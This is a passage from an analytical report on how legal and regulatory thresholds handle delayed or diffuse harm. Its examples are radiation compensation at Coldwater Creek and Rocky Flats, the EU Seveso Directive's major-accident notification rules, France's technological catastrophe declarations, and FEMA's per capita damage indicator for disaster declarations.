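After adjusting for sex, family background and other differences, the researchers found that the odds of having had any cancer were 1.44 times as high within a kilometre of the creek as in the most distant group. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 2.14, so chance could explain that result. The evidence was stronger for cancers that radiation in childhood is known to cause, such as thyroid cancer and leukaemia, for which the odds were 1.85 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.81). Risk also rose steadily with closeness to the creek, as would be expected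 if the creek were the cause.

But the group closest to the creek was small. Only 39 of its members reported cancer, and 11 cases remained when the researchers left out prostate, thyroid and skin cancers, which doctors find more often when they screen more. When the researchers used the NRC's list of radiosensitive cancers instead of their own, those cancers no longer stood out from the rest. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and nobody had measured their radiation doses. People who had already died of cancer could not take part, which may have made the risk look smaller than it was.

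Two earlier government reviews were less alarming. Missouri's health department found a pattern of cancers that didn't suggest radiation, but it studied people who lived in the area from 1996 to 2011, many of whom had not been there as children before the cleanup. A federal health agency estimated past residents' possible doses and concluded that the added risk was low, but it relied on samples taken decades after the waste entered the creek. The baby-tooth study is better suited to finding an effect on children in the 1950s, but it provides little evidence about the sisters, whose exposure came later.

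Even if the study's estimates are exactly right, they would be hard to use in court. Among 10,000 people who grew up within a kilometre of the creek, about 2,400 would have developed cancer anyway and about 700 more because of the creek. The creek would therefore have caused about 23 per cent of the 3,100 cases. In an American civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the patients had no other evidence, all 3,100 would lose, including the 700 whom the waste had made ill. A patient with a rarer cancer or a known high dose would have a better chance.

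### Rocky Flats and the "lesser occurrence"

The neighbours of Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, Colorado, sued over their property, so they didn't have to prove that plutonium had caused anyone's cancer. Dow Chemical ran the plant for the government from 1952 to 1975, and Rockwell International ran it until 1989. That year FBI agents raided the site and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years. The neighbours' claim, filed in 1990, eventually covered every property owner in a 30-square-mile area.

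In 2006 a jury awarded the property owners about $177 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Interest since 1990 brought the judgment to $926 million. The companies appealed, and in 2010 the Tenth Circuit overturned the judgment. As Dow Chemical and Rockwell International's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2015) recounts, the trial judge had allowed the jury to find for the owners because plutonium was present and created a risk, even if the amount was a single atom. The appeals court held that to establish a nuclear incident, the owners had to prove actual damage to their property or loss of its use, and that contamination alone was not enough.

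The owners accepted that they could not prove a nuclear incident, and sought compensation under Colorado nuisance law instead. The companies replied that the Price-Anderson Act had replaced ordinary claims over radioactive releases, so anyone who failed to prove a nuclear incident should receive nothing. In 2015 the Tenth Circuit sided with the owners, according to Justia's summary, *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015). The opinion, by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, treated the contamination as a "lesser occurrence", according to Morgan Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims*. The act is the only route to compensation for a nuclear incident, but on this view it doesn't remove state-law claims over lesser occurrences.

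The stricter definition of nuclear incident that the companies had won in 2010 then helped their opponents escape the act. The companies called this an illogical way around a system that Congress had meant to be exclusive, and they pointed to a federal review that had found no apparent health hazard in the soil around the plant. But under the companies' reading of the law, people whose harm was too slight to count as a nuclear incident would have been worse off than if the act had never existed. A legislature that sets a threshold for special treatment also has to decide whether people below it keep their ordinary rights.

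The companies settled the case in 2016, after 26 years, for $375 million. The owners received about twice the compensation that the jury had set, but only about 40 per cent of the judgment they had won and then lost.

### Payment by place, date and disease

By then Congress had created a different remedy for some victims of slow exposure. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 pays people who were in a listed place during listed years and later developed a listed disease. It covers uranium workers, participants in atmospheric nuclear tests, and "downwinders", who lived where fallout from the tests landed. Claimants don't have to identify an accident, prove negligence or show what dose they received, and the government presumes that radiation caused their illness.

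The act lapsed in June 2024, after paying about $2.6 billion to roughly 41,000 claimants. The Senate had voted that March to renew and expand it, but the House of Representatives never voted on the bill. Congress revived the act a year later in the budget bill that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, as Connecticut Public (2025) reported. The new version doubled the payment to downwinders and added people who had lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

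| Group | Main condition, besides a listed disease | Payment since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | One year in a listed area of the western United States between 1951 and 1962, or from 1944 in New Mexico | $100,000 |
| Test participants | Present at an atmospheric nuclear test | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | One year of work in a listed state between 1942 and 1990 | $100,000 |
| Neighbours of Manhattan Project waste | Two years after 1 January 1949 in a listed postal area of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky or Alaska | $50,000, or medical costs if higher; $25,000 to survivors of someone who has died |

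Hazelwood is on the list, so a former resident with a listed cancer can receive $50,000 without the expert witnesses and years of appeals that the two sisters have faced. A court might compensate none of the 3,100 patients in the earlier calculation, while this programme would pay everyone with a listed cancer. Roughly three-quarters of those payments would go to people who would have fallen ill anyway. That is expensive, but nobody can tell which patients the waste harmed, so the programme can reach them only by paying the others too.

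The boundaries are harder to defend. Someone who lived just outside a listed postal area receives nothing, even though the creek study found that risk declined gradually with distance. Skin cancer isn't a covered disease, although Leung and colleagues counted one common form of it as radiosensitive. The rule for waste sites has a start date but no end date, so a person who moved to Hazelwood in 2015 can qualify on the same terms as a child who played in the creek in 1955. The neighbours of Rocky Flats are not covered, because Congress limited the new category to four states and Colorado is not one of them.

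Fixed sums also lose value to inflation. Uranium miners were already entitled to $100,000 in 1990, which would be about $250,000 in today's money. Because the Treasury pays, the programme also gives private companies little reason to handle waste more carefully.

The greatest drawback has been delay. Congress could draw up its lists only after people had fallen ill, researchers had linked the illnesses to places, and campaigners had won enough votes. The first nuclear test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, but people who lived downwind became eligible only in 2025, 80 years later. People living near Coldwater Creek waited 79 years after the first waste arrived. The new deadline for claims is 31 December 2027, so someone whose cancer appears in 2029 will receive nothing unless Congress renews the act again.

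## Major accidents under the Seveso Directive

The Seveso Directive, the European Union's main law on chemical accidents, is named after an Italian town affected by an accident that killed nobody at the time. On 10 July 1976, a reaction overheated at the ICMESA chemical plant near Milan. The rising pressure burst a safety disc, and a toxic cloud drifted over Seveso. The cloud contained TCDD, the most poisonous dioxin, and affected about 37,000 residents, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*.

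The residents learned what had happened only gradually. According to the United Nations University's *A moral paradox*, the plant's managers told the local authorities the next day that a "cloud of herbicide" had escaped. By 14 July children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. Ten days passed before anyone publicly identified the dioxin, and another ten before it was clear what to do. About 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease, and later recovered. People were more afraid of harm that might come later, such as birth defects and cancer.

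In *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"*, Pesatori, Consonni and colleagues (2009) looked for that later harm over 20 years. They divided the area into three zones by the amount of dioxin in the soil and compared each with the surrounding uncontaminated towns. A rate of 1 in the table means cancer was as common as in those towns.

| Zone | Residents in 1976 | Rate of all cancers | Rate of blood and lymphatic cancers (95% confidence interval) |
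|---|---|---|---|
| A (most contaminated) | 723 | 1.03 | 1.39 (0.52 to 3.71) |
| B | 4,821 | 1.00 | 1.56 (1.07 to 2.27) |
| R (least contaminated) | 31,643 | 0.96 | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |

Cancer overall was no more common than elsewhere. In zone B, 29 people developed cancers of the blood or lymphatic system, about ten more than expected. A separate study of deaths found a similar excess. But Pesatori and colleagues compared dozens of cancers in three zones, and chance alone would produce a few high rates among so many comparisons.

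The result also depended on when researchers counted. According to a review called *TCDD and cancer*, zone A had 16 cancer deaths by 1991, when about 23 were expected, and 42 by 2001, when 41 were expected. In the ten years to 2001, cancer deaths were about 50 per cent above the expected number. The review treats this as a return to normal after an unusually low start, but zone A had so few residents that a small delayed effect is hard to rule out.

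### Three directives and their definition of a major accident

Seveso was one of several accidents behind the first directive, which the member states adopted in 1982. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012) also lists accidents at Flixborough in Britain, Beek in the Netherlands and Velbert in Germany. A second directive replaced the first in 1996, and a third replaced the second in 2012.

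Most of the changes in between followed new accidents. A gas leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 3,000 people in December 1984, and the member states then lowered the qualifying quantities for several toxic substances. In 1986 chemicals from the Sandoz plant in Basel spilled into the Rhine, and the next amendment extended the rules to more warehouses. The 1996 directive made safety reports public and required planners to consider the distance between dangerous sites and homes. An amendment in 2003 followed a cyanide spill in Romania and explosions in the Netherlands and France. The 2012 revision was made because the EU had changed its system for classifying chemicals, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) explained.

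Each of those accidents had a date and a place, which made it easier for politicians to see the gap in the law. But they did not always need an accident to act, as the 2003 amendment also drew on studies of carcinogens and sharply lowered the quantities that bring a site under the directive.

The current definition of a major accident, in *Directive 2012/18/EU*, covers an uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion even if the danger it causes is delayed. The first directive, *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), also covered delayed danger. It followed the Seveso accident, where some of the harm appeared later.

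If a tank of a carcinogen bursts, this can therefore count as a major accident even though nobody will fall ill for 20 years, but a planned release of the same carcinogen through the plant's chimney does not count.

A tank that leaks unnoticed into the ground for years is harder to classify. The leak is uncontrolled, and the definition sets no minimum speed. But people would normally notice the definition's examples, which are a major emission, a fire and an explosion, so the operator could argue that a slow leak is not a similar event. The Institute for European Environmental Policy calls the definition "not precise".

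### Tonnage and the duty to prepare

Because the duty to prepare depends on tonnage, a site can be subject to it for 50 years without an accident. For sites that hold several substances, the directive has an aggregation rule. Officials divide the amount of each substance by its qualifying quantity and add up the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the amount on the site and Q is the qualifying quantity. Suppose a plant holds 60 tonnes of bromine and 15 tonnes of chlorine, which are both toxic. The upper-tier quantities are 100 tonnes for bromine and 25 for chlorine, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2. The plant belongs in the upper tier, although it doesn't hold enough of either substance to qualify on that substance alone. Authorities must also identify groups of neighbouring sites where an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another.

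The directive thus combines risks before an accident but has no similar rule for combining accidents afterwards. If a plant has ten small fires in a year, each involving 1 per cent of the upper-tier quantity, the total is twice the 5 per cent that requires notification. The authorities still don't have to report any of the fires unless one meets another test.

Operators in the upper tier must write an emergency plan for the site and give the authorities the information for a wider plan covering the surrounding area. The authorities must test that plan at least every three years, and people nearby must receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask for them. The case for this preparation rests on the kind of accident the directive covers, since the Commission concluded from 130 major accidents since 1982 that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented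 95 per cent of them. Preparation is likely to be less effective against a harm nobody has recognised yet.

In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 sites, about a third of them in Germany, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). About 43 per cent were in the upper tier. Nearly all of those had an emergency plan for the surrounding area or an exemption, but the authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the plans in the previous three years, which many governments blamed on the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states stopped operations at 67 sites because safety measures there were seriously deficient.

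### Annex VI and the duty to notify

After an accident, the member state must notify the Commission if the accident meets any one of the tests in Annex VI, *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*. The tonnage on the site does not by itself trigger this duty.

| What is measured | Level that requires notification |
|---|---|
| Dangerous substance in a fire, explosion or accidental discharge | 5% of the upper-tier quantity |
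| Deaths | 1 |
| People injured on the site | 6 in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| People injured outside the site | 1 in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Homes outside the site | Any damaged and unusable |
| Evacuation or confinement for more than 2 hours | 500 (people × hours) |
| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone for more than 2 hours | 1,000 (people × hours) |
| Permanent or long-term damage to land habitats | 0.5 hectares if protected by law, 10 hectares if more widespread, including farmland |
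| Significant or long-term damage to water habitats | 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or pond, 2 hectares of delta, coast or open sea |
| Significant damage to groundwater | 1 hectare |
| Damage to property | €2 million on the site, €500,000 outside it |
| Effects in another country | Any, if the accident directly involves a dangerous substance |

The thresholds are lower for harm to people who have not chosen to work at the plant. An accident meets the injury threshold if it puts one neighbour or six workers in hospital, and the threshold for damage to neighbours' property is a quarter of the threshold for damage to property at the plant.

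The tests that multiply people by hours are the directive's best way to measure diffuse harm. If an explosion cuts off the water supply to 400 people for three hours, the product is 1,200 and the state must notify the Commission, even though no individual has lost much. But the two-hour minimum excludes some interruptions that affect far more people. If 10,000 people lose their water for 90 minutes, the product is 15,000, but the interruption is too short to count.

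The Seveso accident would easily meet today's criteria, even without counting cancers. The 723 residents of zone A had to leave their homes, and just over two hours away would already amount to more than 1,400 person-hours. An accidental discharge of 50 grams of dioxins, 5% of the upper-tier quantity of one kilogram, also requires notification, and estimates of the release at Seveso are generally well above that. As with the evacuation costs in the American nuclear rules, an early and visible effect can meet a threshold long before the people exposed fall ill. This helps only if somebody recognises the danger early enough to evacuate them or measure the release, and at Seveso the evacuation began more than two weeks after the accident.

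Annex VI sets no limit on how long after an accident a death can occur and still require notification, whereas the NRC counts casualties for only 30 days. The difference is smaller in practice, because member states must send their information within a year of the accident, and a cancer death 20 years later is unlikely to lead anyone to file a new report.

The EU's 5 per cent test does not set a period over which to measure a discharge, whereas the American reporting rules add up spills over 24 hours. A regulator who discovered that a tank had leaked for three years could reasonably add up everything that had escaped. The operator could reply that the leak was never a major accident, and the annex does not settle the dispute.

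### Near misses and the accident database

Part II of Annex VI covers events below these thresholds. Member states "must" notify the Commission of accidents that meet the criteria, and "should" notify it of other accidents and near misses that they consider of particular technical interest for preventing major accidents. A near miss is an incident that did no damage but easily could have. Part II doesn't use the number of victims as a test, which would make little sense for this purpose because if a valve fails and a second valve stops the leak, engineers at a similar plant have as much to learn as they would from a disaster.

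Member states share these reports through the eMARS database. The European Environment Agency took over responsibility for it from the Commission's Joint Research Centre in January 2026, according to the agency's *About the Industrial Safety site*. The agency had to move decades of reports into its own system and ask each country to confirm them.

The published database contained 87 events for 2019 to 2022, of which 62 were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was neither. The European Commission put the average at 22 major accidents a year, and a news article it published on the same day, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), gave "under 22". The Commission's figure seems to include near misses, since 87 events over four years is about 22 a year, while 62 major accidents is 15.5. The death counts are also inconsistent. The report's text gives 40 deaths, all but one on site,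 but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24.

States can give more than one reason for reporting an accident. The quantity of the substance was the most common, with 34 cases, followed by lessons to be learned with 28, damage to property with 27 and injuries with 16. No state gave immediate damage to the environment as a reason, according to a chart in the European Commission's Estonian edition of the report. States had given it 30 times between 2000 and 2018. Perhaps no accident in those four years damaged even a hectare of lake, or such damage may take longer to establish than a death or a burnt building.

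The yearly counts also suggest that the database is incomplete. It showed 24 major accidents for 2021 but only six for 2022, probably because investigations can delay a report by up to two years. Counts for earlier years differ between sources. The yearly figures in the European Commission's 2021 report average about 16 major accidents for 2014 to 2018, though the Commission warned that the most recent years were probably incomplete. Slides by Maureen Wood, of the Joint Research Centre, give an average of 33 for the same five years. Late reports may explain much of the difference, but the slides may also include accidents outside the EU.

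The number of near misses is the most suspicious figure. Safety engineers generally expect near misses to be much more common than accidents, but the database has fewer than half as many near misses as accidents. With about 11,000 sites over four years, 24 near misses is about one per 1,800 site-years. States may be reporting only the few they find instructive, which is all the annex encourages them to do. Operators also have little reason to volunteer an embarrassing failure that hurt nobody. The Commission said in 2021 that it wanted better reporting of near misses.

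Possible underreporting weakens the Commission's claim that the low numbers are evidence of the directive's success, because nobody can tell how much of a fall comes from safer plants and how much from missing reports. Even a complete count would not show how many accidents would have happened without the directive. None of this proves that states are hiding serious accidents.

The database is even weaker on long-term harm. In 2021 the Commission acknowledged that reports typically describe immediate effects, such as deaths and injuries, and contain limited information about long-term damage to the environment, lost jobs or the effect on a neighbourhood. The definition of a major accident includes delayed danger, but officials usually finish their reports before delayed harm appears.

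### Permits for routine pollution

The Institute for European Environmental Policy divides industrial risks into routine risks during normal operation and exceptional risks when an activity gets out of control. The Seveso Directive deals only with exceptional risks. Many of the same plants also need a permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, which limits what they may release during normal operation.

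A permit limits a plant's releases whether or not an accident happens. The authorities base the limits on the best available techniques for that industry and usually set them as averages over a period such as a day. The operator must measure and report its releases, and it breaks the law if they exceed a limit, even if nobody is hurt. Large plants also report their yearly totals to a European pollution register, whose reporting threshold for dioxins is a tenth of a gram a year.

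Suppose a plant with a poor filter releases one gram of dioxin a week. In a year it releases 52 grams, slightly more than the 50 grams that would require notification if they escaped in an accident. If the plant is working as designed, there is no major accident to report to the European Commission. But the plant exceeds the register's threshold within the first week, and it almost certainly breaches its permit. The register covers the release because it adds up a year of emissions, whether or not they have a common cause.

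The line between an accident and ordinary pollution is partly a convention, as the United Nations University's chapter on Seveso argues. It describes industry as routinely producing waste and pollution, along with occasional incidents. Regulators call an incident an accident once it passes a threshold, though people living nearby may breathe the same chemical from ordinary pollution.

A single release and years of continuous exposure may still do different harm. In Arkansas, supporters of a proposed waste incinerator argued that its dioxin would be safe because it would release a similar quantity to the Seveso accident, which had caused so little visible illness. The chapter questions whether a single release is a good model for continuous exposure. The body has time to remove some of a single dose, but continuous exposure can keep replacing what it removes.

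Each permit covers a single installation, so a family living near five plants may breathe the lawful emissions of all five. Other EU laws limit the total pollution in the air, but only for certain pollutants. A 2024 amendment to the Industrial Emissions Directive requires member states to let people claim compensation when a breach of the rules has damaged their health. That provision does not cover people who fall ill from emissions within the limits. The companies in the Coldwater Creek case similarly wanted compensation to depend on a breach of the rules.

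### France's threshold of 500 uninhabitable homes

The Seveso Directive is meant to prevent accidents, but it doesn't provide compensation when they happen. At Seveso itself, the company accepted blame and soon offered to pay. According to the United Nations University's chapter, this was essential to the town's recovery. The chapter speculates that a company that had complied with a law like the directive might have felt able to dispute its responsibility, and the victims might have spent years in court.

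France addressed part of that gap after an explosion at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse on 21 September 2001 killed 31 people and damaged tens of thousands of homes. A law of July 2003 lets the government declare a "technological catastrophe" after an accident at an industrial site. Home insurers must then pay the full cost of the damage and recover the money from whoever was responsible. Like the finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the declaration spares victims a dispute about fault. It goes further, because the insurer pays before anyone has established who was liable.

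A 2005 decree sets an event-based threshold for the declaration, requiring that the accident has made more than 500 homes uninhabitable. The Toulouse explosion would easily have met this threshold, since it shattered windows and roofs across a large part of the city.

The test was a poor fit for the next French chemical accident to attract national attention. On 26 September 2019, a fire burned about 9,500 tonnes of chemicals and other goods at the Lubrizol plant in Rouen, a Seveso site that makes lubricant additives, and at the warehouses next door. The fire killed nobody, but its black smoke spread soot over the city and the farmland beyond. Many residents reported headaches and vomiting, and eight people who already had breathing problems went to hospital. The authorities stopped farmers from selling produce from the affected area, and some of the harvest had to be destroyed.

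The Lubrizol fire was a notifiable accident under Annex VI, since the damage to the plant alone must have exceeded €2 million. It was not a technological catastrophe under French law, because the smoke dirtied thousands of homes without making 500 of them uninhabitable. The government therefore made no declaration, and Lubrizol set up funds to compensate farmers and local businesses.

Lowering the required number of homes would have done little for the farmers, because the 2003 law covers the insurance that people hold as private individuals and excludes business losses. A declaration would have helped residents with soot on their walls and in their gardens, but a farmer who had to pour away milk would still have needed to claim from Lubrizol.

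## How the United States decides that damage is a major disaster

The United States decides whether to pay for a disaster mainly by using FEMA's per capita indicator, which is now $2.01 of public damage per resident of the state. France, by contrast, counts uninhabitable homes to decide whether an industrial accident is a catastrophe.

When the President declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, a state can receive up to three kinds of aid. Public Assistance pays for clearing debris, emergency measures, and repairing roads, schools, water systems and other public property. Individual Assistance goes to households, and hazard mitigation grants pay for work that reduces future damage. The President can approve one kind and refuse another. The federal government normally pays at least 75 per cent of eligible Public Assistance costs. For disasters declared in 2026, FEMA (2026) set a separate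 threshold of $189 per resident, above which it may recommend a federal share of up to 90 per cent.

### The governor's request and the legal test

After a disaster, officials from FEMA and the state usually assess the damage together. The governor then asks the President for a declaration, FEMA reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the President decides. Tribal governments can apply directly, under separate criteria. By statute, the disaster must be so severe that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments" (quoted in Duffy and Sloan, *FEMA Review Council Report*).

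A state's capability is hard to judge, so FEMA uses the per capita indicator as a substitute. The Code of Federal Regulations lists it as one of six factors for Public Assistance, along with severe local damage, insurance, earlier work to reduce damage, recent disasters and help from other federal programmes. The indicator covers only the estimated cost of Public Assistance, including the part that the state and local governments would pay. FEMA subtracts any insurance that the owners of public buildings had or should have had. Deaths and damage to private homes don't count, so a heat wave that kills hundreds of people but damages no roads or public buildings would add little to the total. FEMA does consider deaths and damage to homes when a state asks for Individual Assistance, which has no equivalent numerical threshold.

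For a state, the calculation takes one line. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *2026 Fiscal Year Damage Threshold for Disaster Assistance* multiplies the population in the 2020 census by the indicator for that year:

5,893,718 × $1.94 = $11,433,812.92

In Wisconsin, a storm would therefore exceed the indicator if it did $12 million of public damage, but not if it did $11 million. FEMA uses a separate county indicator, which was $4.86 per resident in the same year, to decide which parts of a state a declaration should cover. That came to about $4.6 million for Milwaukee County but only $20,679 for Menominee County, which has 4,255 residents and could reach that amount with a single washed-out road.

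FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020) reported that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014, or 84 per cent, met the state indicator. This is limited evidence of the indicator's influence because it covers only declared disasters. It excludes requests that were denied even though the damage met the indicator, and cases where governors never asked because the damage was below it. The other 95 declarations show that a state can receive aid without meeting the indicator.

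### From $1 to $2.01

FEMA used the figure of $1 per person informally from 1986 until it wrote it into its regulations in 1999. In 1986, $1 seemed a reasonable contribution for a state to make out of an average income of $11,687 per person, and it was close to 0.1 per cent of what states spent from their general funds. Prices rose by 51 per cent between 1986 and 1999. FEMA considered raising the figure to $1.51 in 1998 but decided against it after hearing from state emergency officials, so the annual adjustments started from $1.

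| Fiscal year (begins the previous October) | State indicator | County indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $1.11 | $2.77 |
| 2012 | $1.35 | $3.39 |
| 2025 | $1.89 | $4.72 |
| 2026 | $1.94 | $4.86 |
| 2027 | $2.01 | $5.03 |

The 2004 and 2012 figures come from FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*. The 2027 figures, in force since 1 October 2026, come from PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). The National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) gives a 2026 state indicator of $1.97, which doesn't fit the method. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator* used an inflation rate of 2.9 per cent that year, and raising $1.89 by 2.9 per cent gives $1.94.

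FEMA has never raised the floor of $1 million per disaster, and inflation has made it almost irrelevant. At $2.01 per resident, the floor affects only places with fewer than about 500,000 people. Even Wyoming, the least populous state, has more than that, so the floor now matters only for small territories such as Guam.

### The incident period and the three storms

FEMA sets an "incident period" for each disaster, and only damage that results from what happened between those dates counts toward the total. The start date also determines which year's indicator applies. In Wisconsin, the indicator was $11.4 million for a storm that began on 30 September 2026 and $11.8 million for one that began the next day.

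An incident period can cover more than one storm. In August 2026, severe storms, tornadoes and repeated heavy rain hit Indiana over several days. According to an Illinois request described in *Documents show state’s disaster request met FEMA’s threshold* (Szalinski, 2026), FEMA approved a declaration with a single incident period that began on 11 August and had no end date yet. Indiana didn't have to show that each day's rain was a disaster by itself.

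State borders also divide damage. Wisconsin and Minnesota have similar populations, and each now needs between $11 million and $12 million in damage to meet the indicator. If one storm does $10 million of damage on each side of their border, neither state meets it, although the total is $20 million. In Vermont, $10 million would be nearly eight times the amount needed.

Suppose Wisconsin has three storms in 2026, in May, July and September, and each does $5 million of public damage. The total is $15 million, or about $2.55 per resident, well above FEMA's indicator of $1.94, but each storm alone comes to only 85 cents. If all three had hit in the same week, FEMA could have put them in one incident period. Because they are two months apart, it will almost certainly treat them as separate disasters.

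When the governor asks for aid after the September storm, FEMA applies the factor for recent disasters by looking at the previous 12 months. It considers declarations by the governor as well as by the President, and how much of its own money the state has spent. The May and July storms can therefore strengthen the request even if they received no federal aid. But the rule has no formula, so FEMA can give this history as much or as little weight as it likes. It isn't required to add the earlier $10 million to the new $5 million.

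Even a successful request would cover only the September damage. Governors normally have 30 days to ask for a declaration, so it would be too late to request one for the May and July damage. At the usual 75 per cent, the federal government would pay $3.75 million and leave Wisconsin to pay the other $11.25 million. If one storm had done all $15 million of damage, the federal government would pay $11.25 million and Wisconsin $3.75 million. The 12-month limit also leaves a storm from 13 months ago out of the history, although FEMA looks back 24 months for Individual Assistance.

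In 2018, Congress told FEMA to give greater consideration to recent disasters and severe local damage. In May 2019, FEMA told its regional offices to include better information about both in their recommendations, but it left the regulation unchanged because it considered the wording flexible enough. The 95 declarations that fell short of the indicator came before that instruction to regional offices, and the total doesn't separate states with repeated disasters from those with one badly damaged county.

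New Mexico had a similar problem in the autumn of 2026. Hurricane Polo caused a first round of flooding, and more storms followed from 22 to 30 October. *‘Clearly, they missed something’* (Miller, 2026) reports that the later storms flooded thousands of homes and businesses, and that three people died. The governor requested aid for these storms separately. The federal government approved aid for public repairs after the hurricane, but on 2 December it refused all aid for the later storms in a one-page letter that gave no detailed reason. If a single incident period had run until 30 October, the first declaration might have covered the later damage to roads and bridges.

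The size of the damage doesn't obviously explain the refusal. New Mexico has about 2.1 million residents, so it needed roughly $4.3 million of public damage to meet the indicator. Local officials estimated the damage in San Juan County alone at more than $100 million. Much of that was probably to private property, which the indicator leaves out, but the state would have reached $4.3 million if only 5 per cent was public.

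### The case for a higher number

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2012 that the indicator was artificially low. FEMA had not adjusted it for inflation for 13 years, and incomes had risen faster than prices. In the same year, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, found that about a third of the damage assessments would have fallen below the indicator if it had risen with prices from the start. Both wanted FEMA to consider how much money a state could raise. Population is a poor guide to this, because two states with the same number of residents can differ in how many rich companies they have.

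The indicator has not kept pace with Delaware's budget. In fiscal 1987, at $1 per resident, it equaled 0.063 per cent of the state budget. By 2018 it equaled $1.3 million, or 0.032 per cent of a budget of just over $4 billion. Congress wrote the law for disasters that a state cannot handle, and it is difficult to argue that Delaware could not handle $1.3 million of damage.

FEMA has tried several times to shift more disaster costs to the states. In 2016 and 2017 it proposed a "disaster deductible", an amount each state would have to spend before receiving FEMA money for rebuilding. States could have reduced the amount by buying insurance or making buildings safer. FEMA withdrew the proposal after objections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025).

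In December 2020, FEMA proposed to correct the indicator for inflation it had left out, which would have raised the 2019 figure from $1.50 to $2.32, and then adjust each state's figure for its taxable resources. It also wanted to raise the $1 million floor. FEMA argued that small disasters took up staff it needed for large ones. When Hurricane Harvey reached Texas in 2017, FEMA had 692 open declarations and staff working on 32 disasters. Critics replied that states already managed most incidents alone and that the change would put some communities at a disadvantage. FEMA never completed the rule.

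In an April 2025 memo, Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, proposed a much larger increase. He suggested quadrupling the state indicator, according to The American Prospect (2026), and denying all disaster requests for snowstorms. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as an increase of 400 per cent, which would strictly mean five times the current level. It found that 53 of the 76 disasters it examined from 2024 would have fallen below the proposed threshold.

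President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council in January 2025 to propose reforms. Its final report, published in May 2026, recommended an indicator of $2.99 to account for the missing inflation. The table shows each version of the indicator applied to Wisconsin.

| Proposal | Indicator | Wisconsin would need | Estimated effect on past disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since October 2026 | $2.01 | $11.8 million | – |
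| FEMA, 2020 | $2.32, adjusted for taxable resources | Depends on the adjustment | 27% fewer declarations, 2008–2017 |
| Review Council, 2026 | $2.99 | $17.6 million | 29% fewer declarations, 2012–2025 |
| Hamilton memo, 2025 | $7.56, if four times $1.89 | $44.6 million | 70% of the 2024 disasters examined would fall short |

The council's change would have meant about 16 fewer declarations a year and moved about $113 million a year in costs from the federal government to states and localities, according to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*. That averages about $7 million per disaster. The federal saving is a weak reason for the change, because it is only about 0.3 per cent of the $38 billion that FEMA reported committing to disasters in fiscal 2024. Of that $38 billion, $33 billion went to catastrophes that would qualify under any of these proposals.

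A better argument for a higher threshold is its effect on FEMA's staff and on the states' behaviour. In Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policies, told NPR that a higher threshold would encourage states to do more for themselves. A 2015 GAO study of ten states offers some support, as some of them said they could manage without special reserves because they generally relied on federal money. But states that lose the money may repair less, particularly if they are poor.

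Duffy and Sloan point out that Texas has about three times the population of North Carolina but more than seven and a half times the budget surplus. Most states also have no programme to help households rebuild. Worry about losing aid is greatest in rural areas. Brookings' *How do rural communities fit into FEMA’s disaster response and recovery?* (2026) found that rural counties made up almost two-thirds of the counties covered by disaster declarations between 2016 and 2025. That is close to their share of all American counties, so it doesn't show that disasters hit them more often. But repairs there often cost far more than a small local government can raise.

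A higher indicator would also increase the damage a state could suffer from repeated storms without meeting it. At $1.94 per resident, Wisconsin could have three storms of $11 million each, or $33 million in total, without meeting the indicator. At $2.99, it could have three of $17 million each, or $51 million in total. Adjusting for taxable resources would fix the comparison between rich and poor states but would not solve this problem.

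The council did propose one annual requirement, a minimum amount that states would have to spend before they could ask for a declaration, much like the abandoned deductible. A state's spending on three small storms might add up to that minimum, but as described, the requirement would be an additional condition, so the state would still need a disaster large enough to qualify. The council didn't explain how it would calculate the minimum.

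### Payment by wind speed

Under the council's plan, FEMA would also base Public Assistance on a "parametric" formula instead of inspections of each damaged site. The formula would set the payment from physical measurements, such as wind speed, flood depth or earthquake magnitude, and the number of people affected. States would receive part of the money within 30 days and decide how to spend it. FEMA currently approves individual projects and reimburses states later, sometimes after years or even decades.

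It is less clear what would start the payments. E&E News' *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid* quotes the council as saying that the measurements would trigger aid automatically. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the 30 days would run from a federal declaration. This suggests that the President would still decide whether to pay, and the formula would mainly determine the amount.

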